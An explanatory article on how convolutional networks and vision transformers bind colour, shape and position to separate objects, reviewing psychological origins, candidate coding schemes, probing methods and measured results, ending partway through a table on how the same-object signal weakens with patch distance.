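# How vision transformers and convolutional networks bind features to objects in scenes with several objects

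## The problem of keeping objects' features apart

Feature binding is the representation of which features belong to the same object. A feature is any property of an object, such as its colour, shape or position. If an image has only one object and contains red and a square, the square is red. With two objects, the same features can be paired in more than one way, so a visual system has to represent the pairing as well as the features. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied this as the binding problem. It also arises in the two main families of artificial vision networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

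One scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and another contains a blue square and a red circle. Suppose a network represents each object with four numbers, one each for red, blue, square and circle, and represents a scene by adding the corresponding numbers for its objects.

| | red | blue | square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
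| **first scene (sum)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **second scene (sum)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both scenes are represented as (1, 1, 1, 1). No later stage of the network can tell them apart, because identical inputs give identical outputs. The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects. Six objects with six different colours and six different shapes allow 6! = 720 pairings, all with the same sum. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a red apple and a green pear, using neuroscientists' term for it, the "superposition catastrophe".

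Adding position to the list of features does not help. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015) retells Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 example of a network with units for square, triangle, top and bottom. A square above a triangle and a triangle above a square both switch on all four units. Position helps only when the network keeps a separate record of the other features at each position.

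*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction formally, using two codes for a scene. The feature code is a list of zeros and ones with an entry for every feature. The object code has an entry for every possible object, where an object is a particular combination of features. The object code determines the feature code, since a scene with a red square in it contains red, but the feature code does not determine the object code, as the two scenes show. The paper defines binding as specifying the object code, which leaves open how a network might store it.

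### Origins in psychology and neuroscience

von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, located the difficulty in the brain theory of his day, which had "no way to express relations between active cells", for instance that two cells represent parts of the same object. He proposed that synapses switch rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, under the control of correlations between the cells' signals.

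Anne Treisman studied the problem in human observers. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) had six people search cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, search time rose linearly with the number of letters, which they interpreted as people checking the letters one at a time, at about 60 milliseconds each. When the target was a blue letter or an S, so that a single feature identified it, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained the target. They proposed that people register features in parallel across the whole visual field, and that attention then moves from one location to the next, joining the features at each.

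If that is right, people should sometimes join features wrongly when they have no time to attend. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, give the example of someone who looks at a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase and sees a green rose, a red vase and grey leaves. According to a later paper, *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, observers in the laboratory who see a brief flash of blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B or a red A. They make this error more often than they report a feature that was absent, such as the green in a green A. Like the network in the table, they have registered the features but not which ones belong together.

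The argument that artificial networks share the weakness is more recent. Greff and colleagues argued in a 2020 survey that a network cannot combine information flexibly to suit the scene in front of it, because its architecture and weights largely determine how information flows through it and both stay fixed after training. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, went further and wrote that the representations in feedforward convolutional networks "lack any concept of an object". These arguments rested mostly on the networks' architecture and their failures to generalise. Direct measurement inside large vision transformers came later. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, still described binding mechanisms in those networks as unexplored.

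### How the two kinds of network hold an image

Both kinds of network turn an image into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. These numbers are called activations, and each layer computes new activations from those of the previous layer.

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. At each position, a filter takes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The channels together make up the feature map, and the activations at one grid position across all channels form a vector for that part of the image. The next layer applies its own filters to this map, so each of its units depends on a wider region of the image, called its receptive field. In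 the first of the two scenes, the feature map can hold red and square at one position and blue and circle at another. Many convolutional networks end by averaging over all positions. If the channels stand for single features, that average is ambiguous in the same way as the sum in the table.

A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of small squares. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an image of 518 by 518 pixels and patches of 14 by 14 pixels give 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. A learned linear map converts each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a position embedding, a vector that depends only on where the patch lies. Every layer then updates the tokens in two steps. The first is self-attention. From each token *i* the layer computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, all by learned linear maps. Token *i* then draws on token *j* with the weight

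*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query vector, and the layer adds a learned transformation of Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ to token *i*. (Real networks run several such computations side by side in each layer.) In the second step a small network modifies every token on its own.

Information passes between patch tokens only through self-attention, so any representation of which patches belong together has to arise through it. Without position embeddings, two identical patches in the same image would have identical tokens at every layer, because they would start out the same and their identical queries would be compared with the same keys. The matching patches of two identical red cars would then be indistinguishable. Self-attention has little in common with Treisman's attention, because it acts on all tokens at once, whereas Treisman's moves from one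 location to the next.

Many transformers also have an extra token, [CLS], which corresponds to no patch and gathers information from the other tokens. Either its final value or the average of the patch tokens can serve as a summary vector for the whole image. CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, compares one such vector for the image with one for the text. Other vision-language models pass all the patch tokens to a language decoder. A summary vector has no separate places for separate objects, so if it encodes which colour goes with which shape, it must do so through the way it combines them.

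### Possible solutions and their costs

In a conjunction code, a network has a unit for each combination of features. With units for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, in that order, the first scene becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0, 1, 1, 0), which removes the ambiguity. However, the code needs many more units. Eight colours and eight shapes need 64 units instead of 16, and a third feature with eight values raises the count to 512 instead of 24. In general, *k* features with *n* values each need *n*ᵏ units instead of *nk*. Such a code also generalises badly. As Greff and colleagues observe in the 2015 paper, a network with separate units for top and bottom can reuse them for a new shape such as a circle, whereas a pure conjunction code needs new units for every new shape. Comparing objects is also harder, since a unit for red squares and a unit for red circles share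 nothing that marks both objects as red.

Convolutional networks instead keep features apart by location. Each position has its own copy of every feature detector, so objects far enough apart do not interfere. A later stage can also use location as a spatial index, finding where the square is and reading off the colour stored there. The drawback is that the network must compute every feature again at every position, which the 2015 paper describes as reasonable for edges but wasteful for a feature as specialised as a dog's face. Location also does not separate objects that overlap or fall inside the same receptive field. When an object moves, its features appear in a different place in the representation, and nothing marks it as the same object.

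Tags depend less on geometry. All the parts of one object carry the same tag, which differs from the tags on other objects, so comparing two parts' tags shows whether they belong together. In a vision transformer, the tag could be one component of each patch token. The tag has to be independent of the object's features, or two identical cars would receive the same one. A later stage must also process the tags before it can extract any single object's properties. If the network stores each feature only once for the whole image, two red objects create another problem, because the single unit for red then needs two tags. Patch tokens avoid this because each red patch has its own token that represents red.

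The most literal solution is to give each object its own vector, called a slot, with all slots in the same format. The hard part is assigning slots to different objects, because the slots are interchangeable and the model needs some way to distinguish them. The number of slots also usually limits how many objects the model can hold. Slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, makes the slots compete for the image over several rounds. *When Slots Compete* (2026) explains that each patch's weights sum to 1 across the slots, so a patch that goes mainly to one slot contributes little to the rest, and that each slot gathers a weighted summary of the patches that go mainly to it, much as in soft k-means clustering.

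The tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, generalizes slots. It gives object *i* a feature vector *f*ᵢ and a role vector *r*ᵢ, and stores the scene as one matrix, *T* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵀ. If the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, multiplying *T* by *r*ⱼ returns *f*ⱼ exactly. With roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns of *T* are two slots. The network needs a separate role for every object, and it must use the right role to retrieve an object's features.

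The remaining candidate, synchronised activity, comes from von der Malsburg's theory. In synchrony models, units fire rhythmically, and those that respond to the same object fire in step. Some versions replace the rhythm with complex numbers, whose size gives the strength of a feature and whose angle indicates which group it belongs to. Networks of spiking units do not fit the gradient-based training used for nearly all current networks, and they need simulating over time even for a still image. Complex-valued units can be trained with gradients but require special activation functions. Researchers still build such models, and Huang and colleagues cite two from 2024.

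A network may well combine these methods. The standard vision transformer starts out binding features by location, and its design also allows it to learn tags or conjunction codes during training.

### Feature binding and patch grouping

Work on vision transformers often uses "object binding" to mean identifying which image patches lie on the same object. A network can do this patch grouping without binding features. For example, it could assign every patch of a square to group 1 and every patch of a circle to group 2, but keep the colours in one list for the whole image. It could then trace both outlines perfectly but have no record of which colour belongs to which shape. Slot models may come close to this in practice. Huang and colleagues write that such models excel at grouping coherent regions but arguably fall short in feature binding, since they often struggle to associate complex attributes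 such as texture with the right object.

Conversely, a network could bind features without grouping patches. Units that each respond to one combination, such as a red square, anywhere in the image would distinguish the two scenes but contain no information about which patches make up the square. Large objects could produce a milder version of this. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the same-object signal between two patches weakens with distance, so a transformer might represent red and wood grain in every patch of a long red bench but link its two ends only weakly. Evidence that a network groups patches is therefore relevant to whether it binds features, but not conclusive. Li and colleagues state that their study covers binding only at the level of patches.

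### Probes and interventions

Most of the evidence about binding inside networks comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a network whose weights are held fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations *z* and converts it to a probability, σ(*w*·*z* + *b*), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. A quadratic probe instead uses a weighted sum of products of pairs of activations, σ(*z*ᵀ*Wz* + *b*), or σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*) for two tokens *x* and *y*.

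The difference matters because binding concerns relations between patches. Suppose each patch carries a one-number tag, +1 on the square and −1 on the circle. The tags of two patches on the same object add up to 2 or −2, and those of two patches on different objects add up to 0. A linear probe with weight *w* and bias *b* can't separate these cases, because 2*w* + *b* and −2*w* + *b* would both have to be above zero, which requires a positive *b*, while the mismatched pairs require a negative *b*. The product of the tags does separate them, since it is +1 for the same object and −1 for different ones. Self-attention also compares tokens through products, which led Li and colleagues to expect a quadratic signal. Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that linear probes are insufficient for measuring binding.

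A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, every image contains 18 of 64 possible colour-shape combinations, so a probe that always answers "absent" is right 71.9% of the time. Even a high score shows only that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, and the network may never use it.

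To test whether a network uses information in its activations, researchers change part of them and measure the effect on the network's output or task performance. Li and colleagues, for example, took the part of each token that their probe identified as the same-object signal and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Scores on segmentation, the task of marking out regions and objects, went down. If the shuffled part also held some colour or texture, the loss of those features could explain part of the drop. Li and colleagues list the clean split between features and binding as one of their simplifying assumptions.

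## How convolutional networks combine and mix features of different objects

A convolutional network's feature map binds features by location as long as each grid position covers only one object. Later layers can lose this binding when they combine positions through filters, which draw on wider and wider regions, and through pooling, which replaces the activations at several positions with their average or maximum.

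### Receptive fields and pooling

A first-layer unit with a 3 × 3 filter has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. A second-layer unit with a filter of the same size draws on three neighbouring first-layer positions in each direction, so its receptive field is 5 pixels wide. In general, a filter *k* positions wide adds (*k* − 1) × *s* pixels to the width of the receptive field, where *s* is the distance in the image between neighbouring positions on the filter's input map. Pooling in steps of two doubles *s*, so later layers widen the receptive field faster. Six 3 × 3 layers in a row give a receptive field 13 pixels wide, or 36 pixels with 2 × 2 pooling after every second layer. A 10-pixel square and a 10-pixel circle lying side by side can fit inside the 36-pixel field of a single unit.

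*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the influence of pixels across a unit's receptive field approaches a Gaussian distribution, strongest at the centre, and that the effective receptive field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. An object near the edge of the field therefore affects the unit only weakly, so how much the unit mixes neighbouring objects depends on where they lie in the field.

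A convolutional network can't avoid mixing features of different objects just by keeping its receptive fields small. A single pixel is enough to detect red, but a unit can recognise a square only if its receptive field covers enough of the outline, and in a crowded scene a field that large often covers part of a neighbouring object too.

Even then, the network may preserve the pairing, because a filter has a separate weight for each position beneath it and can respond to red on its left together with a straight edge on its left. The network can lose the pairing when it treats positions alike, as global average pooling does across the whole image. Peters and Kriegeskorte write that feedforward convolutional networks "represent things as stuff", where "stuff" means parts of a scene described by summary statistics, as one might describe a texture. A channel's average over all positions is one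 such statistic.

How much information the average loses depends on what the channels represent. Suppose again that one scene has a red square and a blue circle, and another has a blue square and a red circle, with the square always on the left and the circle on the right. A unit that computes max(0, red + square − 1) outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 when only one is. It can act at each position before pooling or on the summed features after pooling.

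| | output on the left | output on the right | sum of the outputs | output if the features are summed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | max(0, 0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | 1 | max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
| blue square, red circle | max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | 0 | max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |

Before pooling, the unit separates the scenes. After pooling, it gives 1 for both, because the summed features are the same. (Averaging instead of summing only divides everything by the number of positions.)

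The separation depends on the max. Without it, the unit would give 1 and −1 at the two positions of the first scene and 0 and 0 in the second, and both pairs add up to 0. This holds for any weighted sum. If *x*ₚ is the vector of features at position *p*, and there are *N* positions, then

Σₚ (*w*·*x*ₚ + *b*) = *w*·(Σₚ *x*ₚ) + *Nb*,

so the total depends only on the summed features, which the two scenes share. The max turns the −1 into 0, which stops the blue circle from cancelling the red square.

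A convolutional network can also mix features within a single grid position. If one position already covers both the red circle and the blue square of the second scene, it holds red, blue, square and circle together, and the unit that detects red squares outputs 1 although the image contains none. This error resembles the illusory conjunctions that Treisman and Schmidt described in people. To avoid it, the network has to combine colour with shape at a stage where it can already recognise shapes but most positions still cover only one object.

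### Location after pooling

A network without colour-shape units could still preserve the pairing through global pooling if its channels combined features with regions of the image. With channels for red on the left, red on the right and so on, the first scene activates red-left, square-left, blue-right and circle-right, and the second activates blue-left, square-left, red-right and circle-right. The pooled vectors differ, and a later stage can use the side to match each colour with its shape. This code needs one channel for each feature in each region, which is far fewer than one for each combination of features when objects have many features. It can't preserve the pairing when both objects are in the same region.

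Convolution by itself would not produce these channels, because a filter has the same weights everywhere and so gives the same response to a patch wherever it lies. But most networks put a border of zeros around each layer's input to keep the output the same size, and this zero padding changes the responses near the edge of the image. For example, if a filter adds up three adjacent values and is applied to a row of eight pixels that all have the value 1, with a zero at each end, the first layer gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second layer with the same filter and padding gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5, and a third gives 13, 22, 26, 27, 27, 26, 22, 13. Each layer carries the effect of the border one position further inwards, so the activations come to depend on the distance from the edge even though the image is uniform.

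Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in VGG16 and ResNet-152, two networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They froze the networks and trained a single 3 × 3 convolutional layer on the feature maps to produce the same gradient, rising from left to right, for every image. On new photographs, the rank correlation between the predicted and true gradients was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the layer worked directly on the pixels. ResNet-152 reached about 0.99 on plain black and plain white images, which have no content that could indicate position.

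Position was easier to read from deeper layers. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 in the first of five blocks to 0.66 in the last. Later blocks have more channels, which probably helps, but the fifth block also had a higher correlation than the fourth, which has the same number of channels. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation for the whole network from 0.74 to 0.38. Removing padding from a trained network also disturbs everything else it computes, so this result is weak evidence on its own. However, when Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch without padding, its segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was 12.3% instead of 23.1%. A larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concluded that a network without padding cannot encode position, and that position information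 helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

Location can also survive global average pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-18 received a small photograph placed in one cell of an otherwise black grid and had to identify the cell. Its last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and the network answered directly from the channel averages. It was right every time on 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids, even when the padding repeated or mirrored the edge pixels instead of adding zeros. A second version randomly shuffled the channels between the pooling and a final linear layer. Its accuracy was 79%, 38% and 21% on the three grids. Shuffling reduced accuracy much less when the task was to recognise what the photograph showed, from 83% to 74% on the smallest grid. The network therefore encoded location mostly in which channel was active.

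Those networks were trained to report location. Islam and colleagues also tested one that wasn't, DeepLabv3, a segmentation network trained on street scenes. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each one's pooled activation changed when the image was mirrored. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the segmentation score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while zeroing 500 random channels lowered it only to 70.5%. Mirroring an image also reverses its shapes, so they repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and found a similar pattern. They also identified channels that responded more to pedestrians on the left of the image than to the same pedestrians mirrored to the right. Zeroing ten of these lowered the score on the left half by 0.6 points, while zeroing ten channels that responded more to pedestrians on the right lowered it by 0.08.

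Channels that respond more strongly to pedestrians on the left are close to the kind of code that would keep features paired through pooling. But the grid experiment used only one patch at a time, and the street-scene experiment did not test whether the pooled vector preserved which colour went with which location when there were two pedestrians.

### Joint coding of colour and form

The red-square unit combines colour with shape directly, but trained networks may not. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, studied five networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs: AlexNet, VGG19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S is a shallow network whose design follows the stages of the primate visual system. It has recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier steps of the computation.

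They showed each network 50 objects in 12 colours, keeping average luminance and saturation the same so that differences in contrast could not be mistaken for differences in colour. For each object, they correlated a layer's activation patterns for every pair of colours. These 66 correlations, which they call the object's colour space, capture, for example, whether the layer represents red as closer to orange than to blue. They then correlated the colour spaces of every pair of objects and averaged the results. The correlation between two objects, such as a top hat and a necklace, is close to 1 if the layer represents colour in the same way for both, and lower if its coding of colour depends on the object.

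In all five networks, the average correlation was above 0.98 in the first layer and fell significantly towards the later layers. It also fell for silhouettes without texture, though in every network except GoogLeNet it fell more for textured objects. It fell even for bars that differed only in orientation, so the networks were not merely responding to differences in size or category.

Training accounts for most of the effect. Taylor and Xu tested 100 untrained copies each of AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random weights, and the correlation fell much less in these. A ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which removes regularities such as bananas being yellow, showed a fall at least as steep as the ordinary version, so the networks had not simply learned the usual colours of objects. The effect was not a by-product of colour fading out in deep layers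 either, since the untrained networks had the weakest colour representation but the most uniform colour spaces.

The result concerns whole layers, and single units can behave differently. An earlier study had found units sensitive to both colour and orientation in the first layer of one network, which seems to contradict the near-independence there. Taylor and Xu explain that the two findings are compatible if, for every unit that prefers vertical red-green edges, another prefers vertical blue-yellow edges, because the layer as a whole then treats the colours alike. Joint coding in late layers can come from many units that each respond to a different mixture of colours and forms, without units dedicated to one combination.

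What this means for scenes with several objects is easier to see in symbols. Suppose that a layer's response to an object of colour *c* and shape *s* is

*r*(*c*, *s*) = *f*(*c*) + *g*(*s*) + *h*(*c*, *s*),

where *h* is whatever the colour and shape parts do not account for separately. Suppose also that the response to a scene is the sum of the responses to its objects. When the response to the second scene is subtracted from the response to the first, all the *f* and *g* terms cancel, which leaves

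*h*(red, square) + *h*(blue, circle) − *h*(blue, square) − *h*(red, circle).

Without *h*, the scenes would be indistinguishable. Taylor and Xu's data suggest that later layers have such a term. Their results held when they replaced the first set of correlations with distances between activation patterns. In a purely additive code, the distance between a red and a blue version of an object would be the same for every object, because *g*(*s*) cancels. The second correlation would therefore stay at 1.

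But Taylor and Xu always showed the network one object at a time, so it could not pair one object's colour with another's shape. They measured the interaction term but did not test the other assumption, that the network's response to a scene is the sum of its responses to the objects in it. If a second object changes how the network represents the first, the term measured on single objects may not apply to scenes with several. Classification training may also do little to make a network represent two objects separately. Greff and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that many popular image datasets contain only one object per image and so largely avoid the binding problem.

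### Responses to pairs of objects

In *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on the same five architectures, using the three highest sampled layers of each. They compared the networks with the lateral occipital area (LO), a region of human visual cortex that responds to objects. Ten people had viewed images of bicycles, couches, guitars and shoes in a brain scanner, either alone or in pairs with one object above the other, and the networks received the same images.

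The first test was a linear regression for every unit in a layer or every voxel (a small volume of brain tissue in the scan). It related the response to a pair of objects to the sum of the responses to the same objects shown alone. A slope of 1 would mean that responses add, and a slope of 0.5 that the response to a pair is the average of the two single responses. In human LO the slope was 0.573 for the 75 most reliable voxels, slightly but significantly above 0.5 and close to the 0.55 found earlier for single neurons in monkeys. Eight of the 15 network layers did not differ significantly from LO on this measure, and the last layer of ResNet-50 had a slope of 0.576.

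A single slope for a whole layer can hide large differences between units. Suppose that two units each give responses to the separate objects that add up to 10, so that averaging predicts 5 from each for the pair. If one unit gives 1 and the other gives 9, their slopes are 0.1 and 0.9. The mean slope is a perfect 0.5, but the pattern across the two units is far from the prediction. Mocz and colleagues found something like this in the networks. Only 5 to 35% of units, depending on the layer, had slopes between 0.45 and 0.55, whereas about 75% of LO voxels did. (A voxel contains millions of neurons, so part of that gap may come from comparing individual units with the pooled activity of many cells.)

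The second test compared whole patterns. In LO, the average of two single-object patterns predicted the pattern for the pair as well as a repeat measurement of the pair did. In the networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was above 0.8 in every layer, but significantly lower than in LO everywhere except the last layer of ResNet-50. CORnet-S, which is recurrent, did no better than the other networks. Training ResNet-50 on stylised images, which pushes it to rely on shape instead of texture, brought the slopes closer to the human value but not the pattern correlations.

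If the response to a pair is the average (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2, each object contributes the same vector at half strength, whatever its companion. This is useful in practice because a linear classifier trained to detect guitars on their own still receives the full guitar pattern, scaled down. Averaging also preserves any pairing information in the single-object responses, as a sum does, because the average is the sum divided by two. Scenes that pair the same colours and shapes differently stay distinct if those responses include an interaction between colour and shape, but not otherwise.

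When responses depart from averaging, one object's contribution changes with its companion. Mocz and colleagues call this a distortion, and suggest that it could help explain why convolutional networks need so much training data and generalise poorly to new objects. They measured the distortion but not these consequences, so the link is a conjecture. A departure from averaging could harm or help binding. It does harm if the red-square unit, with a receptive field covering both objects, responds 0 to a blue square alone and 0 to a red circle alone, but 1 to the two together. Averaging predicts 0, and the response of 1 falsely indicates a red square. But a departure could also differ between the two scenes, which would help a later layer distinguish them.

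The experiment could not show which of these happens because it never exchanged features between objects. Taylor and Xu varied colour and form, but only in single objects. Mocz and colleagues showed pairs of objects but did not recombine their colours and shapes. A direct test would show a network both two-object scenes from the start of this section and check whether its late layers distinguish them. It would repeat this for many colours and shapes, with the objects at varying distances.

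### Newer networks

These measurements cover networks designed between 2012 and 2019. ConvNeXt, a 2022 family of convolutional networks, borrows several design choices from vision transformers but still applies local filters and averages over positions before classification, so the argument about pooling applies to it too. There seems to be little published work on how strongly its late layers combine colour with form, or on how much a second object distorts the representation of the first, so both would need new measurements.

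Recent studies of binding have focused on transformers. Li and colleagues (2025) and *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) both examined only vision transformers, leaving a fuller comparison across architectures to later work.

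## How patch tokens show which patches belong to the same object

An object in a photograph usually covers many patches. For example, a car that fills a block of 10 by 10 patches has 100 tokens. One token may represent red paint and another may represent part of a wheel, but neither alone contains enough information to show that the paint and the wheel belong to the same car.

If every token carried an object label, the labels would be arbitrary, since swapping the labels of a car and a boat would not change the scene described. The only information would be whether two labels match, so the same-object signal is a relation between tokens. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a function φ(*x*, *y*) that takes two patch tokens from the same layer and gives the probability that their patches belong to the same object.

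### Probes for the same-object signal

They trained several probes, each of which combines the two tokens in a different way.

| probe | score for tokens *x* and *y* | what the score can use |
|---|---|---|
| linear | *w*·*x* + *w*·*y* | a weighted sum of the activations in both tokens |
| diagonal quadratic | Σₘ *w*ₘ*x*ₘ*y*ₘ | products of matching activations |
| low-rank quadratic | (*Ax*)·(*Ay*) = *x*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*Ay* | products of any two activations, along a few directions |
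| pointwise class or identity | *p*·*q* = Σ꜀ *p*(*c*)*q*(*c*) | a class or object label predicted for each token separately |

The matrix *A* has far fewer rows than a token has activations, so it keeps only a few directions of each token. In the pointwise probes, *p* and *q* are lists of probabilities that a linear classifier computes from *x* and from *y*. Each probability is for an object class, such as car or boat, or for an individual object in the image. Li and colleagues sampled 64 patches from each image in every round of training, which gives 2,016 pairs per image.

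Comparing the linear probe with the diagonal quadratic probe tests whether the signal depends on products of activations. Both probes have one weight per activation, so neither is larger. The diagonal probe did significantly better, as one would expect if patches of the same object have matching tags.

The low-rank probe did better still, which suggests that the signal is spread over many activations and not confined to a few dedicated ones. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that a token has two activations, *x*₁ = (*t* + *f*)/√2 and *x*₂ = (*t* − *f*)/√2, where *t* is an object tag and *f* is a feature such as brightness. Adding the products of matching activations in two tokens gives

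*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = *t*ₓ*t*ᵧ + *f*ₓ*f*ᵧ,

which mixes agreement in the tag with agreement in brightness. No other choice of diagonal weights isolates *t*ₓ*t*ᵧ either. The low-rank probe can do it with a single row, *A* = (1, 1)/√2, because *Ax* = *t*ₓ.

The class probes test whether the network only recognises what kind of thing each patch shows. If a pointwise probe gives every patch on two cars a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "boat", its score for any pair of these patches is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whether they lie on the same car or different cars. Li and colleagues also trained a pairwise version, which uses the same formula but learns directly from whether two patches belong to the same object. It did better than the pointwise probe, which they attribute to information lost when each token is reduced to a class. The pairwise probe also had the advantage of training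 on the question it was tested on.

In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe was the most accurate probe from the middle layers onwards. This vision transformer learned without labels, by training a student network to match a teacher network's output for altered views of the same image. Li and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 encodes cues to an object's identity as well as its class. But a quadratic probe could also beat a class probe by linking patches that are close together, because tokens contain information about position and neighbouring patches are more likely to share an object than distant ones.

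### Accuracy across models

The probes' test images came from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. In 72.6% of patch pairs, the two patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The quadratic probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, at layer 18 of 24. This reduced the error rate from 27.4% to 9.8%, or by about 64%.

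| model | how it learned | probe accuracy | baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | matching views of the same image | 90.2% | 64% |
| supervised ViT-L | predicting ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L | matching images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

Model size made less difference than training. The smallest DINOv2 reached 86.7%, and the largest, DINOv2-Giant, reached 88.8%, slightly less than DINOv2-Large.

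The table follows the later version of the paper. An earlier version had the same three lower scores but assigned them differently, with 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the supervised model. The abstract on Li and colleagues' conference page still describes the signal as much weaker in supervised models than in MAE. The earlier version was internally inconsistent, since a figure caption in its appendix describes MAE as staying close to the baseline.

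The earlier version also gave reasons for this order. It argued that MAE's training should encourage grouping, because filling in a hidden patch requires working out which object the patch belongs to, and that training on ImageNet labels should not, because they name only the main object in a photograph. Both arguments are plausible, but the later figures go against them. The comparison also varies more than the training objective. CLIP normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so Li and colleagues enlarged each photograph and cut it into crops of that size. Each CLIP token could therefore draw only on the part of the scene inside its crop.

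Some of the probe's accuracy comes from plain similarity between tokens. A single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings gave 77.16%, slightly more than the quadratic probe achieved on MAE. Li and colleagues also tried the dot product, the network's own attention scores, and cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They trained only a bias for these, and all three did worse than the quadratic probe. However, the paper's formulas put a minus sign in front of each similarity, which gives more similar patches a lower probability of sharing an object. If this is not a misprint, the three baselines were bound to do poorly.

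The attention score is a natural comparison because it has the same form as the probe. If a head's query is *W*_Q*x* and its key is *W*_K*y*, their dot product is *x*ᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*y*. The network learned the matrix *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K during its own training, whereas the probe learns its matrix from labelled pairs. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) builds on this similarity by looking for the signal in the query-key, query-query and key-key comparisons that frozen attention heads can make.

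### How the signal weakens with distance

Mayank Singal's October 2026 preprint, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tests whether the probe's success depends on the two patches being close together. If tokens carried a true object label, the probe should link two patches of the same object equally well however far apart they are.

Singal trained a quadratic probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then measured how often it linked two patches of the same object at various distances. To describe the result he fitted the curve

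*P*(same | *d*) = *a*·exp(−*d*/λ) + *c*,

where *d* is the distance in patches, λ sets how fast the probability falls and *c* is the floor that it approaches. He tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fit gave λ ≈ 5.5 and *c* ≈ 0.43, so the part above the floor shrinks to about 37% of its size with every 5.5 patches of extra distance.

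Large objects contain more distant pairs than small ones, so a fall with distance could really be an effect of size. Singal therefore measured the fall separately for objects of different sizes. On ADE20K, DINOv3 gave these probabilities, with sizes and distances both in patches:

| distance | size 8–16 | size 16–32 | size 32–64 | size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
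| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

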